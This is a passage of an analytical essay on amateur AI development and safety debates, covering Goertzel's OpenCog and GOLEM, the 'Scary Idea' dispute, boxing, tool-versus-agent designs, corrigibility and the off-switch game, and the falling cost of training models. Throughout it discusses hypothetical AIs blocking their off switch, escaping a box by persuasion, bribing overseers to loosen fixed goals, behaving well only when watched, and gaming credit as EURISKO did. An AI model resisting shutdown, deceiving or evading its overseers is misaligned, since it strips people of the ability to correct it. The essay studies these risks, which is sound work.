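The research is open to amateurs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski, who had no funding for the project himself, asked for people to work on tiling for ten hours a week. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, four people joined in spring 2025, two of them became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, and the weekly meetings continued afterwards.

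Someone who wants to build a program can use much less of this research. A proof checker can confirm that a rewritten sorting routine still sorts correctly, but not that a rewritten AI is still good for people. If the builder writes down a proxy, such as the number of rooms cleaned, a proof that the program will keep its goal shows only that it will keep pursuing that proxy.

Weaver's restriction is more practical because it doesn't depend on solving Löb's problem. An amateur can run the code that approves changes on a separate machine, where the program can't edit it, and require his consent for any change that affects the goal. With a language model, he would have to rely on tests instead of proofs, so the arrangement's reliability depends on the tests and how carefully he reviews the changes. If the program proposes 1,000 changes a night and he can read only 20 of them properly, he has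 to either limit it to 20 a day or let 98% of them through unread.

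## OpenCog and the dispute over whether an AI can be raised to be good

A builder who can't prove that an AI will keep its goals might hope to raise it to be good instead. Ben Goertzel has planned to do this for decades. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he recalls that Yudkowsky visited his New York company, Webmind, in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to write his own AGI. Goertzel later became head of research at Yudkowsky's institute. He left on friendly terms, still disagreeing with Yudkowsky about fundamentals.

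Goertzel is not an amateur by ordinary standards. The CV on his website (Goertzel, 2021) lists a doctorate in mathematics and about 150 papers in refereed journals. But he began OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008 without a worked-out theory of how his AI would keep its goals. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, published the same year, Goertzel (2008) described "goal drift", in which an AI revises its code for various reasons and accidentally ends up with different goals. He wrote that he "certainly didn't answer the question" of how to prevent it.

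### Many methods and one memory

OpenCog followed two earlier systems, Webmind and the Novamente Cognition Engine. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes a design in which several learning methods share the Atomspace, a large network whose nodes and links can represent facts, procedures and goals. One method reasons from uncertain facts, another evolves small programs through variation and selection, a third looks for patterns, and a fourth allocates computing time among items in the network.

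Goertzel expected each method to help the others when they got stuck, and he called this cognitive synergy. Suppose an OpenCog robot has to find a lost toy. Its reasoner could follow thousands of chains of inference, most of them useless. If the pattern finder has recorded that lost toys usually turn up near the sofa, the attention method can favour facts about the sofa, and the reasoner will try those first.

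The system acts by estimating which procedures tend to achieve which goals in the present situation. It has several top-level goals, and Goertzel's examples include joy, growth, choice, survival and the discovery of new things. An AI with several goals is less likely than the cleaning robot to sacrifice everything to one score. But a system with survival among its goals has a reason to block its switch from the start, whereas the cleaning robot did so only because it helped it clean rooms.

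Goertzel's plan was to give a young AI goals that looked friendly and then teach it in the company of people. He and Stephan Bugaj described stages of ethical development, based partly on Jean Piaget's theory of how children learn to think. At first the AI shows empathy only erratically. It then learns the golden rule and the conventions of the people around it, and later uses reason to form its principles into a consistent system. In the last stage it can examine and revise even its deepest beliefs, which means it could also abandon its ethics.

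In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee a friendly AGI, but they thought builders could still improve the odds.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010) answered the Singularity Institute in an October blog post, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" is his name for the claim that an advanced AGI built without proven Friendliness would probably end the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself. It runs roughly as follows.

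1. Most possible minds do not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that has them only approximately may still do great harm.
3. An AGI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, in what the institute called a hard takeoff, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts without proven Friendliness will therefore probably be fatal.

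Goertzel granted that the argument made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

He objected least to the first premise, but thought it irrelevant because "nobody is advocating building a random mind." He expected people to build what he later called "mind children", starting from some version of human values and an initial purpose of serving at least some humans. A commenter on LessWrong added that a program picked at random usually crashes at once, so we can learn little from "most possible minds" about the ones that engineers get to work. Both points are sound. The first premise shows that a builder won't get a good AI by luck, but not how often a builder who tries to make one will fail, which depends on how much room for error there is.

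The second premise is about accuracy. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that losing a single part of human value, such as boredom, could ruin everything. Suppose an AI scores each day by how pleasant it is, ignoring boredom. If the best possible day scores 10 and the days of a varied week average 8, seven repeats of the best day score 70 and the varied week scores 56, so the AI gives people the same day forever. But if people enjoy each repeat only half as much as the one before, the seven repeated days are worth about 20 to them, less than the varied week.

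Goertzel doubted that human value was fragile, because it has changed over the centuries, differs between cultures, and will probably go on changing along with technology. This is a good reason not to build one generation's morality permanently into a machine. But people who disagree about religion or property still get bored, feel pain and love their children, so we can't infer from their differences what would happen if an AI lacked one of the things they share. The boredom example also has a gap, because the AI can impose its week only if nobody can complain and change it.

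The third premise is meant to fill that gap. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. Meanwhile, researchers would study artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, and use the experiments to develop a theory of AGI ethics. Humanity could then decide whether to go further or pause. He didn't claim to know the odds of a good outcome if an AI that seemed friendly, but hadn't been proven so, underwent a hard takeoff. He expected the odds to depend on features of the AI that nobody could yet identify, so he rejected the word "probably" in the conclusion but didn't replace it with "probably not".

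### Whether lessons carry over

Kaj Sotala, who was working for the Singularity Institute, thought Goertzel's complaint about random minds was fair. In *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft for comment, he set out to show that even an AI with friendly-looking goals, a roughly human-like design and a caring upbringing would very likely turn out unfriendly.

Sotala argued that an AI will act on our intentions only if it has the concepts that make them up, such as "happy" or "harm". Nobody can fully define these concepts, so the AI must learn them from examples, which leave the same ambiguity as Hibbard's smiles. Human children settle on much the same concepts because they have similar brains, which an AI lacks. An AI's concepts are also likely to be opaque, so its teachers can't look inside to check them. He thought a small difference could be fatal, and that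 an AI with nearly everything right but a different concept of time might destroy humanity.

Suppose a teacher gives a young AI 20 lessons in sharing, and it shares its toys every time. It may have learned "share with others" or "share when the teacher is in the room". The teacher could find out which by leaving the room and watching through a hidden camera, but only if she thinks of doing so. A teacher of children rarely has to think of such tests, because she was once a child and can guess which wrong ideas a child will form.

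One reader objected that Google Maps finds the right McDonald's without having human concepts. Another said the argument assumed an AI with a rigid utility function. Sotala denied this and compared an AI's goals to hunger, which people feel without first asking what it evolved for. The argument therefore also applies to OpenCog's mixture of drives. A reader with a background in theoretical computer science found the whole draft fuzzy, because it never defined AGI and its numbered premises made informal ideas look rigorous.

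The weakest step in Sotala's argument is the inference that an AI whose concepts differ from ours will cause a catastrophe. People constantly misunderstand one another's concepts, and they mostly survive because they can argue, refuse and correct each other. Sotala rules this out in his opening premise, that the AI's behaviour will sooner or later be beyond our control. If that premise is wrong, a badly taught concept is a minor problem that the teacher can correct.

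### When a mistake can be survived

A first failure is survivable if people notice it, can still stop the system, and can live with the damage already done. Goertzel's artificial toddler would meet all these conditions, as EURISKO did when Lenat caught its cheating rule. An AI that can predict its teachers and copy itself elsewhere might meet none. Progressing gradually from one to the other helps only if what the builder learns on a weaker system still holds for a stronger one. That could fail if, for example, a toddler AI shares its toys only because it can't yet get away with taking them.

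Joshua Fox and Sotala defended imperfect safety measures in a 2013 post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They noted that OpenCog and the few other AGI designs they could examine were big, messy systems to which a pure theory of Friendliness would not apply. They preferred a 40% chance of something that works 40% of the time, or 16% overall, to a 10% chance of complete safety. They also wanted researchers to pursue both approaches, since a proof may contain an error or fail to describe the machine that people build. In the comments, a cryptography researcher gave the example of a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

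Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas that their inventors thought had a 40% chance of working but that he knew had no chance. His main reason was that risk builds up over many self-modifications. If the imperfect measure works 40% of the time but the chance of achieving it is less than 25%, attempting complete safety becomes the better bet. But he didn't show that every such measure would fail, and the numbers on both sides were intuitions.

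In the same discussion he conceded that alarms could be useful, such as one that goes off when an AI starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. But he thought a builder should respond to an alarm by giving up the whole approach, and that it would be suicidal to correct the AI and declare it back on track.

For example, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing an AI with a good goal, and an alarm catches 90% of bad goals and never goes off for a good one. The first attempt gives a good AI 10% of the time, an undetected bad one 9% of the time, and an alarm 81% of the time. A builder who gives up at the first alarm therefore ends up running a bad AI 9% of the time. One who patches the AI and tries again until the alarm stays silent ends up with a bad one 9 times out of 19, or about 47%, because retrying eliminates only the bad AIs that the alarm can detect.

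This treats each patch as a fresh guess. A builder who understands why the alarm went off can do better, and Goertzel hoped experiments would bring that understanding. The two positions are closest here. Yudkowsky wanted builders to isolate part of the problem and solve it in a way they could check, and they can do that with experiments on weak systems as well as with proofs.

### Finishing second

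A careful builder may also be too slow. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's account of giving up his early plans, Shane Legg predicted that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving it before starting to build was unlikely to be first. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lends this some support by stating that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites "over and above" those for misaligned ones. If both kinds of project need ten years of capability work and the careful one needs five more for theory, the careless one finishes five years earlier.

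According to Fox and Sotala, people at the institute answered that a good theory of Friendliness would also be a good theory of intelligence and would put them ahead. Fox and Sotala doubted this, arguing that any real machine would need shortcuts and compromises that the theory didn't supply, and that a team willing to use whatever heuristics worked would have a decisive lead.

Vladimir Nesov replied to Legg that there was no point in getting there faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. He said a project that leaves out Friendliness to save time is "just working for destruction". He agreed that thinking about AGI designs might teach a researcher something about Friendliness, but he wanted researchers to do this only to learn, not to build an AGI.

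Nesov is clearly right about a project whose AI would certainly be bad. When the outcome is less certain, the answer depends on how much the extra speed reduces safety. Suppose a careful project has a 20% chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 50% chance that its AI is good, for a total of 10%. If cutting corners raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to 5%, the total falls to 3%. If the second falls only to 30%, the total rises to 18%. (These totals leave out the chance that a rival's AI turns out well.) A builder who cites the race as a reason to hurry therefore needs an estimate of his own chance of getting a good result, and a builder without a theory doesn't have one.

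Yudkowsky suspected that many AGI researchers never made the estimate. They could easily imagine a headline about a rival's success, he wrote, but the possibility of killing everyone by their own mistake wasn't as real to them. He admitted that it was unsafe to say what other people were thinking, and his guess doesn't affect whether the race objection is correct. One reader of his post suggested that one group could finish the theory while another finished the AI, and they could then combine the two. This requires a design that can incorporate the theory late, and Yudkowsky thought that adding Friendliness to a finished AI would be harder than building the AI.

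### GOLEM

In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) proposed a design for keeping an AI's goals fixed. The Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture is a wrapper that could go around OpenCog or another system. Goertzel offered what he called an "informal but careful argument" that such an AI could keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence, a property he called steadfastness.

The wrapped AI acts by means of an operating program, which GOLEM can replace. A searcher proposes candidate programs. For each candidate P, a predictor estimates the probability of each possible future world W, and a goal evaluator gives that world a score G(W). A fixed metaprogram then installs the candidate with the highest value of

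Σ P(W | P) × G(W),

which is the expected-utility rule applied to whole programs instead of single actions. GOLEM can replace the predictor as well. A hard-wired tester checks each new predictor against a database of the AI's history, to find out how well it would have forecast events that have already happened.

The fixed version of GOLEM never changes its metaprogram, tester, goal evaluator or database structure. The AI can become far better at searching and predicting while still choosing by the same standard. Because it never has to approve a new standard, it largely avoids Löb's obstacle.

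The argument holds only if the goal evaluator is right from the beginning, though Sotala's difficulty with concepts applies to it in full. The evaluator must also recognise what people care about in the descriptions of worlds that ever more advanced predictors produce, and the predictor must be reliable about situations missing from its history. If a household robot has spent 1,000 days cleaning, the tester can reject a predictor that gets cleaning wrong. But when the searcher proposes a program that hires people or writes software, two predictors with equally good records on cleaning may disagree completely about the result.

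The fixed parts must also stay fixed. In some ways, Goertzel preferred an adaptive version of GOLEM, in which everything can change. He thought it peculiar to permanently constrain an advanced mind with rules written by a much less advanced one. By 2024 he had come to doubt that fixed parts could work at all in an AGI at or above human level. Goertzel (2024) argues in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that the adaptable parts of such a system will often find ways around the rigid ones, and that the AI could ask people to change what it can't change itself, bribe them, or negotiate with them. If so, the fixed GOLEM is safe only as long as everyone with access to it refuses to make those changes.

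He now proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the AI should revise its goals. Some use the contraction mapping theorem. A rule F is a contraction if applying it brings any two points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The theorem guarantees that applying F repeatedly leads to a single point that F leaves unchanged. Suppose x is the weight that an AI gives to people's welfare, and each revision replaces x with 0.5x + 3. An AI that starts at 10 moves to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and approaches 6. The rule leaves 6 unchanged, so the goal is stable there.

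An AI that starts at 2 also approaches 6. In this simple version, the final goal depends on the revision rule and not on the starting goal that the builder taught. A goal can therefore be stable without being the one the builder tried to teach. Goertzel applies the theorem to probability distributions over the states of a whole system, where the rule could be far more subtle, but a builder would still have to show that the rule converged on something good. He describes his proofs as rough sketches and does not expect anyone to solve the general problem fully.

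### What came of both sides' expectations

Goertzel's main experiment never took place, because OpenCog never became capable enough to be raised as a general intelligence. He and his colleagues used it in practical applications and many research prototypes, then began to rebuild it as OpenCog Hyperon. In 2021 he wrote that nobody had yet built a human-level AGI. His team was still creating Hyperon in 2025, and there is no sign that it has since become a general AI. The project therefore hasn't tested Goertzel's belief that a good upbringing would work, or Yudkowsky's that it would fail.

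Language models took the lead instead. In 2021, Goertzel increasingly suspected that logic-based AI, combined with neural networks, would come into its prime within five years. He thought language models could serve as oracles to help Hyperon learn language. He still thinks they lack the architecture for human-level AGI at any size, but they have become far more useful than anything in the OpenCog line.

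They nevertheless strengthen his objection to the first premise. Companies don't draw minds at random, and models trained on human writing handle everyday concepts better than Sotala's argument would suggest. Progress has also come through many releases over several years, so developers have had many mistakes to learn from. That is closer to Goertzel's picture than to a sudden jump from a weak program to a superintelligence, although it doesn't settle how fast progress would be once AIs did most of the research.

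Goertzel also makes the stronger claim that intelligence and values go together in practice. He thinks language models show this, just as mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. But he also cites developers' ability to influence the models' behaviour through training, which is evidence that upbringing matters rather than evidence of a natural link between intelligence and kindness.

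Sotala's other worry, that nobody would be able to inspect an AI's concepts, has held up well, since a model's concepts are spread over billions of numbers. Legg was also right about the race. The first systems came from companies that had no proof of Friendliness, including the one he co-founded. In an April 2022 post, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post, which *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, began by declaring that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

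Yudkowsky and Soares no longer need the premise about random minds, because they argue in their book that developers grow modern AIs by training and don't understand what they get. Goertzel accuses them of treating a beneficial AGI as impossible, but a reader of his article pointed out that their claim is about AIs built with anything like current techniques. Hyperon is a different kind of system, and its designers can at least say what each part is for, but they would still have to find out what goals it had learned from its teachers.

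Goertzel also wants thousands or millions of people to build and govern AGI in the open, because open-source software is often safer than closed software. Many readers can find bugs in shared code, but if the AI's goodness comes from its upbringing, publishing the code doesn't pass that goodness on. Anyone could download the untaught system, give it a different goal and skip the years of teaching.

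## A friend about to write an AI, and the limits proposed for it

Most people who decide to write an AI have neither Goertzel's training nor his colleagues. Armstrong (2010), in *Advice for AI makers*, asked LessWrong's readers what to tell one of them, a friend who was about to throw himself into AI programming. The friend came from mathematical cryptography, and Armstrong thought a major success unlikely. He called the advice "don't do it" vital and good but didn't expect the friend to follow it, so he wanted to know how to make the work less dangerous.

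Yudkowsky offered no quick fix and described Friendly AI as a problem that would take several geniuses a decade or two. He considered AGI easier but still very hard, and thought this was why "the hordes of would-be meddling dabblers" hadn't yet killed everyone. He judged Goertzel, then his own institute's research director, in the same way. He wrote that he and Goertzel each considered the other mostly harmless. When a reader asked whether this was because of Goertzel's good sense or his inability, Yudkowsky replied, "Wholly perceived impotence."

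Paul Crowley compared the right advice to the cryptographer's rule against designing your own cipher. He argued that even a slightly better chance of stopping the friend would probably do more good than any safety tip, and that offering tips would weaken the message. His argument depends on how good the tips are. A tip that halves the danger does as much good as a 50% chance of talking the friend out of the project, and Armstrong saw little hope of talking the friend out of it.

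Vladimir Nesov advised anyone who wants a useful tool to learn statistics and machine learning first. For a self-improving AI, he recommended studying mathematics and computer science, but added "just don't do it as AI", since most AI techniques don't work for Friendly AI. An anonymous commenter suggested choosing simple properties the code should have and proving them with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. A builder might prove, for instance, that his program never writes outside one folder, which can make that limit more reliable.

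### A narrow subject

Wei Dai doubted that Nesov's two kinds of project would stay separate, because any AI might realise that it could build another AI to do its job better. A commenter called Morendil answered that a chess program can't come up with this idea, since it can't set itself arbitrary sub-goals. JGWeissman added that such a program has no model of anything outside the game, so it can't plan to block a switch either. The Utrecht essay later made the same point.

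The builder gets a program that only plays chess, and even that program could benefit from looking beyond the current game. Another commenter, wedrifid, pointed out that a good program would benefit from knowing its opponent's past games and psychology. The past games are only lists of moves, but to use the opponent's psychology the program would have to model a person. Wei Dai expected developers of specialised programs to adopt more general techniques as these improved, perhaps without thinking much about the danger.

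Mathematics looks like a subject that can be both narrow and useful. In the 2009 discussion under *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a commenter proposed a self-modifying AI that receives a theorem and may output only a proof or a refutation. The builder would reset its memory after every run. The commenter thought the system quite likely wouldn't work, but argued that it would be safe to try.

An objector replied that a mathematics machine would have limited uses, so people who learned how it worked would have a strong incentive to adapt it to other subjects. The proposer answered that this was an argument against working on any AI. He was right that the objection applies widely, but it still shows that limiting an AI to mathematics protects people only from copies that keep the limit.

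*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* allows a wider range of problems, such as protein folding and writing software to a specification, if someone can check the answers efficiently. The check catches wrong answers but covers only what the specification mentions, so a program that sorts a list correctly could pass even if it also deletes the user's photographs. The post opens with the warning "don't try this at home" because its author, who saw no catastrophic flaw, couldn't rule one out.

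### A fixed amount of computing

A commenter called JamesAndrix imagined a very small project. A program would receive a description of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and write a second program to solve it. The first program would do nothing else and would have a fixed amount of memory and computing power. He thought this was safe and might teach something useful about Friendliness.

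JGWeissman called it a red flag to use fixed resources to contain a process that the builder doesn't understand. JamesAndrix explained that he meant the limit to be part of the goal. If the program found a flaw that gave it access to the internet, it would work around the flaw, because its task was to solve the puzzle with only the memory it had. This safeguard is stronger, but it requires the program to correctly identify what counts as its own memory. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that an AI's definition of "resources" may change as it learns more about the world, much as the cleaning robot's definition of a room could.

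A cap on hardware limits how many plans a program can examine. This protected the agent that looked at only 10 of 1,001 plans, though it also missed most of the good ones. But if the agent can rewrite its code to judge each plan in a fiftieth of the time, it can examine 500 plans on the same machine, and its risk of disaster rises from about 1% to 50%. The builder therefore has to keep both the program and the hardware from changing.

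### No outside connection

The commenter zero_call recommended a sealed system. The user would choose all its inputs, and the machine would have no robotic arms and no means of unexpected communication. Once the AI was good enough, its builders could work on making it friendly without risking the world.

Isolation can keep a program's mistakes on one machine, but it also prevents the program from using live information or connecting to other systems. A person is still in contact with the AI. Another commenter pointed to Yudkowsky's "AI-box" experiment, a role-play in which he played a confined AI and persuaded someone to release him, even though that person lost money by doing it. The public details confirm that this happened but don't explain how. Zero_call found the experiment unconvincing, and Nesov thought people were usually too certain that isolation would fail, although the stakes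 might justify the worry.

Even if the seal holds, the AI's builders would still have to decide whether to use anything it produced, and its good behaviour in confinement might not continue outside. When somebody suggested testing an AI in a simulated world unlike ours, such as a gas giant, JamesAndrix replied that success would produce an "untrustable genie", a very powerful optimiser whose goals nobody could prove anything about.

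### Answers without actions

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that the Singularity Institute was neglecting a much simpler precaution. A LessWrong user reposted this part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky distinguished two kinds of program, agents and tools, which both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives.

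His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick him. In *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the plan to kill everyone, while a person reading both plans would choose to cure diseases.

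Karnofsky meant an AI with no overall goal, not one with dangerous goals kept in a box. He thought almost all existing software could already run this way. He expected a general AI of this type to help so much in working out Friendliness that it might make earlier theory on the subject unnecessary.

Yudkowsky replied that "show the user a plan" sounds simple only in English. Deep Blue chose each chess move by searching a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may not even be able to verify that the protein folds as predicted. The builder could tell the tool to prefer plans and explanations that people understand, but the tool would then be choosing its words for their effect on the user.

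Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how this could go wrong from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the tool's prediction accurate.

The example is an objection to a tool that chooses its reports by their predicted results, but not to one that prints the highest-scoring route in a fixed format and has no model of the reader. Karnofsky's proposal is therefore sound for plans that a person can check, such as a route to the airport. It offers less protection when the plan involves an unfamiliar protein, although a tool would be most valuable for problems that people can't solve themselves.

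### A goal that can be finished

An AI whose utility is the number of paperclips can always increase it by making another. In Armstrong's thread, Peter de Blanc suggested a utility of 1 if the universe contains at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise, which also limits how much utility the AI can get. He was trying to design an AI that might bargain with AIs in other universes, and he soon lost confidence in the idea.

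A commenter called kim0 compared two strategies in the board game Othello. One has an 80% chance of winning by 60 discs to 0, and the other a 90% chance of winning by 33 to 31. If a loss counts as zero, a program that maximises its expected number of discs would choose the first, because 0.8 × 60 is 48 and 0.9 × 33 is 29.7. A program that maximises its chance of winning would choose the second. Kim0 thought a friendly AI would be the second kind of program, and likened it to a paperclip maker that avoids destruction by aliens or other unknown forces.

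A ceiling on the score removes the cleaning robot's reason to clean extra rooms, but the robot can still gain by making sure it reaches the ceiling. Suppose it scores 1 if it cleans ten rooms today and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. If it starts work immediately, its expected score is 0.9. If it has time to block the switch and still clean ten rooms, blocking the switch raises its expected score to 1.

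The builder could tell the robot to accept any plan with at least an 85% chance of success. Starting work immediately would then be acceptable, but blocking the switch would be too, so the builder would need another rule to exclude it.

### Willingness to be switched off

The last limit is a motive, so the builder has to put it inside the AI. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Armstrong, wanted an AI that would tolerate correction and shutdown, not deceive or manipulate its programmers, help keep its safety measures working, and preserve these properties in any system it built. They tried to alter a utility function so that the AI would allow a shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best result was an AI that was indifferent between disabling its switch and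 switching itself off. The cleaning robot's builder faced a similar difficulty when he had to count a switched-off day as exactly 12 rooms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the robot's goal instead. Their robot is designed to satisfy its owner's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately and bypass its off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

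Suppose the robot might use a strong solvent on a stained carpet. The result is worth +10 to the owner if the solvent suits the carpet and −10 if it doesn't, and the robot is 60% sure that it does. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner knows the carpet and always decides correctly, waiting for his decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because he stops the robot whenever the solvent is unsuitable. The robot therefore prefers to leave the switch alone.

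| How sure the robot is | Acts immediately | Waits for an owner who is always right | Waits for an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the owner is always right, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does better whenever it has any doubt. If the owner can be wrong, the robot in this example defers only while it is more likely to be wrong than he is. His chance of being wrong is 10%, so the robot waits when it is 60% sure, with a 40% chance of being wrong, but acts when it is 99% sure, with a 1% chance.

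A robot should sometimes overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot uses its own beliefs to compare its judgment with the human's. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) separates the true value of an action, which the human knows, from the robot's subjective estimate of it. A robot that is mistakenly 99% sure the solvent is right for the carpet will still overrule an owner who is wrong 10% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human isn't fully rational, and warns against building AI on learning models that don't account for it.

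Deference also leaves the robot idle while it waits. To make the robot defer, the builder must make its goals depend on its owner's wishes and have it treat the switch as evidence of what the owner wants, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 design. Doing that is part of the Friendly AI problem, so deference can't help an amateur avoid it.

### What an amateur can apply, and why owners remove it

Armstrong's friend could have limited the program from outside by choosing a narrow task, capping the computing time, disconnecting the machine, and reading each answer before acting on it. None of this requires a theory of goals, and proofs of simple properties would make some of these limits more reliable. The limits work best on a program too weak or too narrow to represent them. He could also give the program a task with an end, but it would still have a reason to guard the task. To make it defer to him reliably,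 he would need to know that its uncertainty about his wishes was accurate, which he couldn't easily check.

The external limits are also easy to remove. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool becomes an agent when somebody changes its instruction from displaying the best action to carrying it out. Commenters on his argument expected people to do this for speed, as they already had with trading programs and autopilots. Yudkowsky observed that much software never asks permission because getting a person's approval would be more trouble than it was worth. Isolating an AI has similar drawbacks. Tim Tyler, a commenter in Armstrong's thread, wrote that a builder who doesn't test his AI in the real world won't really know whether it works and can't use it to raise money.

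Karnofsky replied that a programmer who releases an agent to gain power is ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore a theory of Friendliness too. He wanted security measures against such people. This is a reasonable answer to a reckless builder, but a careful owner may also drop a limit that seems no longer necessary. Karnofsky himself suggested letting a tool skip some human reviews of its data collection once experience showed that those steps worked as intended.

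The harm may also fall mainly on other people. JamesAndrix suggested giving the AI a device that could kill its programmer and an apparent reason to use it. He wrote that if the programmer broke into a cold sweat at every test run, everyone else would probably be all right.

Suppose a shopkeeper's program proposes 200 price changes a day, and he spends a minute checking each one, which takes more than three hours a day. After two weeks he has approved 2,800 changes without finding a bad one, so he lets the program make them itself, much as the owner of a modern agent program may stop approving its actions one by one. If one proposal in 5,000 would ruin him, he had about a 57% chance of seeing no such proposal in those two weeks. Once he stops checking, he can expect a ruinous change about every 25 days.

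## What one developer can build or run at home

An amateur's AI would need far more capability to endanger large numbers of people than a shopkeeper's program needs to ruin the shopkeeper. Yudkowsky suggested that ordinary people would gradually gain that capability. His "Moore's Law of Mad Science" holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The name refers to Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* treats Yudkowsky's version as tongue-in-cheek.

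Unlike the quantity in Moore's prediction, the IQ needed to destroy the world can't be measured, so Yudkowsky's law is a slogan about the direction of change. Taken literally, it would lower the threshold from 160 to 150 in 15 years. On the usual bell curve, about 1 person in 31,600 has an IQ of 160 or more and about 1 in 2,330 has 150 or more, so the number of people above the threshold would grow about 14-fold. The Effective Altruism Forum post *open problems in the law of mad science* takes the worry seriously but calls the law "vague and imprecise". It asks whether the threshold falls at a constant rate and what drives the fall, and suggests economic growth as the main cause.

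Intelligence may not be the main obstacle. Anura, a commenter on a 2015 blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, expected to find enough information online to build a nuclear bomb but saw no way to get the materials. For AI, the materials are computing power and trained models, and there are figures for how much of each one person can get.

### Training a model from scratch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *nanochat* in October 2025. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code train a small chatbot from start to finish. Training takes four hours on a rented machine with eight H100 chips, which are made for data centres. The machine costs about $24 an hour, so the total is about $100.

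Karpathy compared talking to it with talking to a kindergartener. In his sample run, it solved about 8% of a set of school maths problems and scored 32% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would get 25%. In a post also called *nanochat*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked one of these models about dogs, and it answered as if it were a vet who had worked with more than 1,000 of them. A larger version costing about $800 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but was far weaker than GPT-5.

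The price of training a model at GPT-2's level is falling fast. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and that by January 2026 Karpathy could train a better model with *nanochat* for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A later version of *nanochat* cut the cost to $48.

Leading models take far more computing power to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated how many arithmetic operations some of them required. The last two columns below show what that many operations would cost at nanochat's price and how long they would take on its rented machine.

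| Model | Operations in training | Cost at nanochat's price | Time on nanochat's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, $100 version | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $100 | 4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $10.5 million | 48 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $52.5 million | 240 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1.25 billion | 5,700 years |

Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, and the costs exclude staff, data and failed experiments. If the cost of training GPT-4 also fell 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $1,000 in about 12 years. Better methods found since 2023 have probably shortened that wait, but the companies keep advancing too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for 100 million runs of nanochat.

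Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that with enough computing power, any good hacker might be able to build an AI. Karpathy's project supports him in that its code is short and public. But one person can't afford the computing power needed to turn it into a leading model.

### Leaving the research to an agent

A developer might get round this if a small AI could improve itself. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) automates part of improving a small model. An AI agent edits the file that defines the model and its training, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how well it predicts text. The agent keeps the change only if the result is better. It can run about 100 experiments overnight on a single chip. Karpathy put the code that measures the results in a separate file and told the agent not to edit it. This is a weaker version of what Lenat did after EURISKO's rule H59 took credit for other rules'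 discoveries. Karpathy also told users to "disable all permissions", presumably so that the agent wouldn't keep stopping to ask for approval.

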